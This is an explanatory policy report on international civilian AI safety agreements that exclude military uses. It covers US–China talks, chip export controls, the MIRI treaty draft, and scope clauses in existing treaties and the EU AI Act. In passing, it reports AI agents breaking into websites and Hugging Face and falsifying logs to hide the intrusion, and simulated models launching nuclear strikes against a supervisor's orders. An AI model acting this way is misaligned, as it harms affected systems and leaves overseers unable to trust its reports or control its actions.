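# Designing international agreements on civilian AI safety that exclude military uses

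## What a civilian AI safety agreement is

In a civilian AI safety agreement, governments promise to make artificial intelligence safer but exclude the systems that their armed forces and intelligence services build. The parties might agree to test new models before release, warn each other about accidents, or hold their companies to a common standard. Supporters hope that excluding military and intelligence systems will bring in rivals who would refuse a broader agreement, above all the United States and China. The closest those two countries have come is a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, which they agreed on in September 2026.

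### How a frontier model comes about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2026 these models can write software, reason about scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A developer needs compute, data and algorithms to make one. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run a model, though engineers also use the word for the number of operations the chips perform. Data is the text, code and images the model learns from, and algorithms are the procedures that govern the learning. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI attributed the recent jump in ability to gains in all three, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

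In training, the model makes a prediction about a piece of the data, and the algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve the next prediction. The chips repeat this an enormous number of times. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Training occupies large data centres for weeks or months, but copying the finished weights takes only a file transfer. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model open-weight. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer has little power to control or withdraw them, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Compliance with a safety agreement is therefore easier to check during training, when there are data centres to inspect, than after the weights are released.

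Companies build most frontier models because they have the resources to do so. The UN's scientific panel found that computing power, data and engineering talent sit with "a handful of firms in a handful of countries" (quoted in McNeil 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*). Firms can also raise the money, and they expect to earn it back by selling access. According to Zhao, Chinese developers face the same commercial pressure: a firm whose compute costs exceed its funding may postpone training, and one whose investors want growth has reason to release products sooner. So a government that signs an agreement on frontier AI is mostly promising what private companies will do, and it needs domestic law, or at least some leverage over those companies, to keep its promises.

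The United States and China matter most because they have the leading AI companies. Most of the top laboratories are American. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that in September President Donald Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Trump has reason to exaggerate the lead, but few people dispute that the United States is ahead. China's weak point is hardware. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese efforts to build a home-grown supply of AI chips were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An agreement that both countries joined would cover nearly all frontier AI development for now. If either stayed out, the agreement would miss a large part of that development, and its members would worry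 about falling behind the country outside it.

### Which systems count as civilian

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) defines civilian AI as all AI except systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. The paper contains the most detailed proposal for an agreement limited to civilian AI, under which an international body would certify that each country's AI regulation meets a common standard. In a summary of the proposal, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack explain that they exclude military and intelligence systems because they expect these to need a distinct regulatory approach.

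Here, an AI system counts as civilian or military based on who built it and for what purpose, not on how powerful it is. A company's chatbot is civilian even if it could help a criminal attack a power grid, while a simple image classifier that a defence ministry builds to pick targets is military. Hard cases, such as a commercial model that an army later buys, are common, and treaty drafters have handled them in different ways.

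An agreement can exclude military uses through an explicit clause or through the subject the parties choose to discuss, and both are already routine. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves defence and national security out of its survey because so many of the laws it covers exclude them. Rules for those fields fall under a separate legal regime and are often in unpublished documents, so an outsider cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

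International forums also treat civilian and military AI separately. The UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, did not cover military use. Its negotiators largely avoided the question of how someone might turn civilian advances into weapons, according to *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Diplomats who do discuss military AI, meanwhile, have kept to systems that armed forces develop. This leaves a significant gap, since the study lists influence operations, cyberattacks and weapons development among the possible misuses of civilian systems.

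### Safety agreements, arms control and export control

News reports often run together three kinds of policy that have different aims and bind different people.

A safety agreement aims to prevent accidents, criminal misuse and loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. These events can harm every party, whoever causes them. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that AI agents from the American company OpenAI recently hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories then reported similar incidents. The US–China incident channel is a safety measure, though a limited one.

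Arms control limits what armed forces may have or do. The longest-running AI example is the effort to regulate lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once switched on. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2017 under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the SIPRI yearbook (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), describes the group's slow progress. States agree that humanitarian law applies and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They still disagree about whether the word "lethal" belongs in the description of the weapons, and about whether a system must perform all three functions to count. Bruun and colleagues observe that these disagreements reflect states' own interests in which weapons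 a future instrument would cover. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate such an instrument, while others replied that existing law is enough. This record partly explains why designers of safety agreements would rather not include military systems.

Export control denies a rival the inputs to a technology, and one government can impose it without the rival's consent. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that administers these controls, announced a rule on 15 November to stop foreign companies from getting round existing chip restrictions through "remote access". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this means renting the computing power of chips in another company's data centre. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the law on renting them in third countries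 was less settled.

The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country on a restricted list. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also extends the licence requirement to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is US-owned. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen.

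The boundaries blur in practice, sometimes deliberately. Bessent defended the American lead as a safety measure in its own right, calling Chinese models dangerous and strong US laboratories the best defence against them. The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues would ban chip exports to uncertified countries to make them join. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, has proposed pacing frontier development while preserving the US lead, partly by ending chip sales to China. Zhao seems right that Beijing will probably judge such a package by its competitive consequences as well as its safety benefits, since a rival that accepted it would be helping to secure its own disadvantage.

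The phrase "human control" causes similar confusion. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", which is arms control. Xi's own appeal was about AI in general. According to Global Times (2026), he called for the two countries to guard against its safety risks and always keep it under human control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

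### The legal forms

Governments can put an agreement into several forms, from heavy to light:

- A treaty binds its parties under international law. It takes the longest to negotiate, and in the United States it normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The weapons convention of 1981 is one.
- A political declaration states shared intentions without legal force. The United States and nine partners signed one on 15 November 2026, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. China is not among the signatories.
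- A memorandum of understanding sets out who will do what on a narrower subject, usually without legal force. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to sign one on crisis communications between their militaries.
- A technical arrangement settles practical matters between agencies, such as contact points, test methods or the format of a report. The AI incident channel would probably take this form.

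There is little public record of that channel. The White House announced it, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, in a fact sheet quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). (The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence".) Xinhua, China's state news agency, carried a matching statement of a few lines in *Urgent* (2026). Governments can set up light arrangements like these quickly and revise them as the technology changes, but they can abandon them just as quickly.

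### What would make an agreement workable

Here, a workable agreement is one that rivals would join and comply with, that would let each tell whether the others were complying, and that would make them safer.

It is easy to meet some of these conditions by giving up on the others. Two governments can readily join a dialogue and comply by attending, but their companies may change nothing. The spoken understanding on military decisions concerns a grave matter, but neither government has said how the other could check it. Excluding military uses clearly makes it easier for governments to join. The effect on safety is harder to judge, because a dangerous system in a military laboratory is still dangerous if the agreement does not cover it.

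Monitoring means gathering information about what a party does, for instance by counting the chips that enter a data centre. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping its promises. A government that monitors extensively may still be able to verify very little if what it sees is consistent with both honest behaviour and cheating.

### Where the main governments stand in late 2026

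Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that within days he was also saying that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. These positions are compatible if the United States objects to global bodies but not to bilateral deals, and its conduct in 2026 is consistent with that. The offer has limits, since after the September summit Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes" and was not looking to open American AI to China.

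China wants both talks with Washington and new international institutions. In 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which would set governance rules and might be based in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In July 2026 he again called for shared rules and technical standards. Chinese domestic documents also show concern about frontier risks. A national standards committee has published a safety framework that names the risks of models deceiving their evaluators, escaping test environments and improving themselves. The framework is guidance, and Zhao notes that it gives no outside evaluator an enforceable right of access to training. Beijing has been no more specific than Washington about what the two countries would do together. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no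 particular safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The United Nations provides a forum and shared evidence, but has no power to regulate. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full assessment is due in 2027. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Governments then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where each had an equal seat. In the written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to put building up their own AI capacity first, while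 most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

The November chip rule complicates all of this. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times. Xi still promised more cooperation on AI that week. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so talks on AI safety may soon have to continue during a renewed trade fight.

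## The argument for leaving military uses out

The people who want to start with civilian AI do not assume that military AI is safe. Trager and colleagues accept that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that competition between them can become much more severe than competition between firms. States in such a contest may take large risks. Their example is the first nuclear test, which the Manhattan Project's scientists carried out although they saw a small chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. They still want governments to regulate civilian AI first, for these reasons:

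- Private firms lead AI development. Nuclear weapons and the internet began in state programmes, but companies build most frontier models. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. The serious risks should therefore appear in civilian systems first.
- Civilian regulation is feasible now. By 2023 all the leading AI states were discussing domestic rules, and aviation and shipping offered working examples of international ones.
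- Arms control is slow and often fails. An agreement on military AI is worth pursuing, but it will probably take prolonged effort, and civilian rules should not wait for it.

The claim about private firms matters most for safety, because without it there is little reason to think a civilian agreement would cover the dangerous systems. The other claims are about what governments will sign. The paper adds in a footnote that military regulation is also urgent and that governments should pursue it in parallel, so the proposal concerns the order of work and does not drop military AI.

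### Firms still lead, and armed forces are now their customers

Companies have kept their lead. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, according to Stanford University figures cited in Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The paper compares this output with the $15 million annual budget of the main federal agency for testing AI. The US government cannot build frontier models with that kind of money, so it buys them instead.

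In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The department now runs tools based on these prototypes on its classified networks. *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (Reuters, 2026) reports that by May 2026 it had agreements to put seven companies' technology on those networks. By then, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, which was five months old. In August the department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the platform, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent,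 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

Military use of AI goes beyond office work. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude models during the Iran conflict and in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Much less is publicly known about how China's military uses AI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

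Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over terms of use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and said a private contractor could not dictate how the state uses its tools. When the talks collapsed in February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, a label that bars Pentagon contractors from using its tools. Anthropic sued. OpenAI signed a deal within hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* reports that OpenAI accepted all lawful purposes but kept the right to build in technical safeguards, and that its models would run only on cloud networks and not inside weapons. OpenAI spoke of human "responsibility" for the use of force, where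 Anthropic had asked for human "oversight". The difference could matter a good deal, since a government can assign responsibility after a weapon has fired. Another company's contract does call for human oversight in any mission where AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

Trager and colleagues were therefore right about who builds the leading models. But because militaries rely on those models, it is harder for an agreement to avoid affecting them. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how much compute a company may use to train a model. The limit would apply only to civilian developers, but each army buys from those developers and would also have to wait longer for better models. Defence ministries would have good reason to oppose it. A military exclusion can reassure them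 about light duties, such as testing a model before release or reporting an accident. It offers much less reassurance about limits on capability, which would do most to slow a dangerous race.

### Could governments take over the leading projects?

Trager and colleagues wrote that the private sector led "at least for now". The obvious way for that to change is a government takeover, which would be expensive. The four contracts of July 2025 are worth at most $800 million, less than 2 percent of what American firms invested in AI in 2022.

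The dispute with Anthropic suggests that the US government can also put heavy pressure on a company without owning it, but that pressure has limits. In May, while the supply chain label was still in force, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's Mythos model a "separate national security moment" because of its advanced cyber capabilities, Reuters reported. A government without access to a model it considers that important, even by its own choice, has a motive to secure control of the next one.

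The other route is a new state project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, has drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They judge that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet but may appear once governments recognise what is at stake.

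Either event would badly weaken a civilian agreement. If a state took over a laboratory for military purposes, the agreement would not cover the models built there from then on, even though the same engineers were training them on the same chips. This loss would come just as governments came to see AI as decisive. Drafters could reduce the damage by requiring consultations when a laboratory changes ownership, or by basing some duties on the size of a training run rather than on who pays for it.

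### Has civilian regulation become easier to agree?

Leaving military uses out has worked only in a narrow sense. In 2023 Trager and colleagues recommended that governments use a global summit to plan the certification body they proposed and agree on its structure within six months. Three years later, no such body exists. Washington and Beijing instead have the September dialogue and incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments, none of which obliges companies to do anything.

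Both governments also lack some of the domestic laws and institutions that even this would need. Lee and Hedlin wrote in October that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills had stalled in Congress, and a White House accord on superintelligence sets no duty or deadline for reporting to regulators. China's formal rules go further. Its internet regulator recently required safety testing and protection against loss of control, but several agencies share the oversight of AI companies, and none specialises in AI safety. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents before it could pass the news to the other.

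The two governments at least have a real accident to discuss. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

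That still falls short of a common standard. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The 2023 claim holds up for talks and warnings, but the evidence from 2026 mostly counts against it for binding rules on companies.

### Is arms control really slower?

Arms control has historically taken a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years before signing the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, and the talks on autonomous weapons that began in 2017 have not produced a treaty. Agreements also lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

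Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, credit arms control with restricting missile defences, cutting the number of warheads on each missile and eliminating entire classes of nuclear weapons. This record makes it harder to say that arms control usually fails, but the two researchers, who work at a US national laboratory, still consider it unprepared for AI. Drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they note that private companies drive the technology, that software needs far less physical infrastructure than a bomb, and that the state of the art may change before diplomats finish negotiating.

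All three difficulties also apply to civilian agreements. Secrecy is the special obstacle to military ones, because an inspection that proves compliance may also reveal information a rival could use in a war.

In 2026, progress on military AI did not lag behind progress on civilian AI. The September summit that produced the AI incident channel also produced a promise of a memorandum between the two militaries, and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions followed in November. Bessent said that this understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The leaders evidently did not need to finish the civilian talks first. However, VOA reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the meeting, and an unwritten promise is a poor test of how fast arms control can proceed. Governments can make declarations about military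 AI as quickly as about civilian AI, but it is unknown whether they can agree on binding and verifiable terms equally quickly, because they have not done so for either.

### Would civilian rules change military practice?

Trager and colleagues expect civilian agreements to influence military AI in several ways. Military technology usually depends on civilian technology and supply chains, so safer commercial models should lead to safer military ones. People could come to expect armed forces to meet civilian standards of reliability. Inspectors could also try out monitoring techniques on companies before anyone proposes them for military sites.

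The purchases of 2025 and 2026 strengthen the point about supply chains. If a company must test a model for deception or for attempts to escape its operators' control, an army that later buys the model benefits from those tests. The army would presumably want them, since commanders have no use for a system they can't control.

One of the main ways companies prevent misuse of civilian models is by having them refuse to help with things like cyberattacks or weapons. An army may want help with exactly those things. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports that the Pentagon sought an AI tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". An army can also avoid refusals by modifying an open-weight model itself. TechSpot notes that Nvidia's open models are useful to the Pentagon partly for this reason.

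Civilian tests may also miss dangers that arise only in military use, because a company that tests a model as an office assistant would have no reason to look for them. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers had five commercial language models act as national leaders in a simulated world. The models could negotiate, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Both studies were simulations with models that are now old, and they do not show how a current system would behave inside a real command structure.

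Civilian rules will therefore probably improve the basic reliability of military AI, but they are unlikely to limit what armed forces do with it. When Anthropic tried to impose such limits by contract, the government replaced it with other suppliers.

### Objections to the exclusion

A system that escapes human control is dangerous whoever owns it. Defenders of the civilian approach can reply that armies adapt models that companies have already trained, so rules on company training would address most of the danger at its source. That reply is good as long as companies do the training, but it does not cover changes an army may make after buying a model, such as connecting it to classified networks, giving it new tools and removing some of its refusals.

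An accident in that setting would also be harder to explain to a rival. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that it was not attacking if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The other side would have much stronger doubts if the agents came from a military network, and a channel limited to civilian systems would not cover such an incident.

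Critics also argue that military rivalry is a main cause of the race, and that an agreement that omits it leaves that cause in place. Statements by American officials offer plenty of evidence for this. Michael said the Pentagon's tools were meant to secure "an unfair advantage" and "absolute decision superiority". Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. Defenders can answer that commercial rivalry is also a cause, and that civilian rules can address it, because if every firm must run the same tests, none loses customers by running them. This is true, but such rules can achieve only so much, because a government that believes it must win will accept safety measures that cause little delay but resist any that would make it lose its lead.

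A government could use the exclusion to hide a restricted project by moving it into a defence programme, which the other parties have agreed not to inspect. The temptation would depend on what the agreement requires. A government would have little reason to move a laboratory to avoid reporting an accident, but it might do so to evade a ban on the largest training runs. The move would also have drawbacks, since the state would have to pay for the chips and engineers, and the developer could no longer sell the result openly. There is no public evidence that a government has done this to escape an AI agreement, but that is little reassurance because no AI agreement yet would be worth escaping.

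Finally, a partial agreement may use up the political will for a fuller one. Leaders could point to a hotline as proof that they have dealt with the problem. This worry is reasonable given McGuire's remark that the current results may be near the limit. But officials who have exchanged test methods or handled a real incident together may also find a fuller agreement easier to reach. Even Scher and colleagues, who want the most demanding agreement, propose to reach it in stages that start with confidence building and transparency.

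### The comprehensive alternative

The MIRI draft starts from a different view of the danger. Scher and colleagues believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would plausibly cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to make such a system reliably pursue human goals. On this view, certifying that a country meets the common standard would not help, because nobody can yet write a standard that would make superintelligence safe. They see stopping development, perhaps for decades, as the only acceptable course until researchers have solved the problem.

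A stop has to cover everyone. One proposal estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. It calls for these two countries to lead a coalition and recruit nearly all other states through shared benefits and, if necessary, sanctions. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council in which each has a veto.

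The draft's core duties bind governments as well as companies. Each party promises not to develop superintelligence itself and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The same double promise applies to large training runs, with limits that depend on the total number of operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
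| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already public in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a developer could not legally train another model at that scale. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms. A fixed limit would gradually stop working if that research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that once needed nine times as much computing.

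They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, verification might leak sensitive information, and the world would forgo some useful AI. They also admit that the political will does not exist, but expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the risk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that any kind of arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said he would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that destroy "trillions of dollars of value", and a halt to frontier training almost certainly would do so.

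Supporters of broad limits do have a precedent in START, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as perhaps the closest existing agreement to what they need. The treaty set detailed technical limits on the weapons that mattered most to both sides, with elaborate ways of checking them. It ran for a fixed 15 years and let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Rivals can evidently accept military limits when they have a way out, but six months might be a dangerously short warning for superintelligence.

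A civilian agreement is inadequate if the risk is as great as MIRI believes, however politically convenient it may be. But if the main near-term dangers are accidents and criminal misuse of commercial systems, waiting for a comprehensive treaty would leave them unmanaged for years. The staged plan narrows the practical disagreement, because both camps would begin with transparency and confidence building and would disagree when somebody proposed limiting training by the state itself.

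### Separate talks in parallel

A middle course is to hold civilian and military talks at the same time, without delaying either for the other. The 2023 footnote recommends this, and the two governments are doing roughly that. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported the incident channel and the military memorandum as separate results of the same summit.

Separate talks let engineers compare test methods without settling the rules of war, and let officers build a crisis line without access to a company's models. If one set of talks fails, the other can continue. Military talks can also begin with something less than a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which reduced risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons.

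The main weakness of separate talks is that they can miss commercial models used by militaries. Civilian negotiators can treat a chatbot on a classified network as a military matter, while military negotiators concentrate on weapons. The SIPRI study of civilian AI found a similar gap in UN diplomacy. The vague wording of the September texts may help, since it does not confine the dialogue or the incident channel to civilian AI. Bessent's list for the November talks also mixed the two subjects, with "keeping human judgment firmly in command" next to the testing of models. The governments could therefore assign military use of commercial models to either group of negotiators, or to a joint one. Both sets of talks also depend on the same two leaders, so both would probably suffer if relations broke down.

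A civilian agreement on its own would look better if companies kept their lead in training frontier models, if armed forces bought models with the safety tests intact, and if disputes over weapons began to hold up work on accidents. The case for a comprehensive agreement would become much stronger if a government started to train frontier models itself or took over a laboratory, or if a military system caused a serious loss of control. That case would also need some sign that leaders would accept limits on their own programmes.

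Parallel talks should be judged by whether both sets produce texts that people can act on. The civilian texts would need to define an incident and require companies to report one. On the military side, the promised memorandum and a written version of the Shenzhen understanding would be a start. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

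## Where the line between civilian and military is drawn

Negotiators who decide to leave military AI out still have to write the exclusion. The wording determines how easily a government can escape the agreement by relabelling, which means calling a civilian project military so that the rules stop applying to it. Treaties on shipping, aviation and nuclear power have excluded armed forces for decades, and two recent AI instruments do so as well. Drafters have used four tests:

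- Who owns or operates the system. Ownership is usually easy to establish, but a government can take a project out of the agreement by buying it.
- What the system is for. This test follows the use, whoever the owner is. A government can get round it by describing a project as defence work, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise.
- Whether the purpose is exclusively military. A system with any civilian use stays under the rules, but a separate version that the developer supplies only to the armed forces escapes.
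- What type of facility it is. The agreement defines the sites it covers, and work anywhere else escapes.

Many real clauses combine these tests. The definition by Trager and colleagues, for example, depends on both who builds a system and why.

### Shipping, aviation and nuclear clauses

MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, comes closest to a pure ownership test. Its Article 3(3), as published by InforMEA, a UN-backed portal for environmental treaties, exempts warships, naval auxiliaries and other ships that a state owns or operates, as long as it uses them "for the time being only on government non-commercial service". A state-owned tanker that carries oil for paying customers therefore has to follow the pollution rules, and a ship can move in and out of the exemption as its work changes. Governments also promise that their exempt ships will act consistently with the convention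 so far as is reasonable and practicable, without impairing their operations.

The founding treaty of international civil aviation, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, does not apply to "state aircraft". Article 3 defines these by use rather than ownership, as aircraft used in military, customs and police services, so the passenger jets of a government-owned airline are civil. State aircraft still may not fly over another country or land there without its permission, and governments must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for them. Under Article 4, states also agree not to use civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the convention's aims.

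The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety defines its scope by type of facility. It covers land-based civil nuclear power plants and the on-site storage and waste facilities that serve them. Submarine reactors and weapons plants fall outside this definition, so the convention needed no separate military clause. Research reactors are also excluded, although most of them are civilian. The approach suits power plants because they are large, fixed and easy to recognise. Data centres share those features, but a model trained in one can be running in another the next day.

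The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a procedure for states that want to move nuclear material from civilian to military use. It inspects nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons under agreements that follow a model text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a military use that its other promises allow, such as submarine fuel. The state must tell the agency, confirm that the material will not go into explosives, and agree with the agency on the period or circumstances in which inspections will be suspended. It must also keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no say over the military activity and no right to classified information about it.

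### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Article 3 of the treaty, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, treats national security differently from national defence.

A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. This exclusion rests on an understanding that such activities will comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence" without qualification.

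This difference has an institutional cause. According to the official commentary (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took the defence sentence from the organisation's founding statute, which keeps it out of defence matters. The sentence is therefore weak evidence of what governments would accept in a treaty negotiated elsewhere. The security exception, according to the same commentary, applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. The convention still covers the other uses of a system that also has security uses, and it covers ordinary police work.

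In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin (2024) still regard the security exception as far too broad. They work for the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, and contrast the exception with the practice of the European Court of Human Rights, which usually asks whether a government's restriction of a right in the name of security was necessary and proportionate. The convention lets a government set aside the convention's own duties, such as assessing and documenting risks, without meeting that test. The government's other human rights obligations still apply, in defence as well as security.

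Two non-military gaps in the convention may matter more for frontier AI. Each party chooses how to deal with private companies and may rely on voluntary measures. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. A company could therefore train a powerful model and keep it inside its own laboratory without most of the convention applying.

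The treaty is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed. Countries that took no part can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if all the parties agree to invite them.

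### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act binds companies directly, but Article 2 exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to both ministries and private firms.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, an explanatory paragraph from the law's preamble, works through what happens when a system crosses the line:

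- A system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act, and its provider must comply. An army may still use it for military purposes outside the rules.
- A civilian system that an army puts to military use is outside the Act for that use.
- A military system that someone uses for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, comes under the Act. Whoever uses it that way must make sure that it complies.

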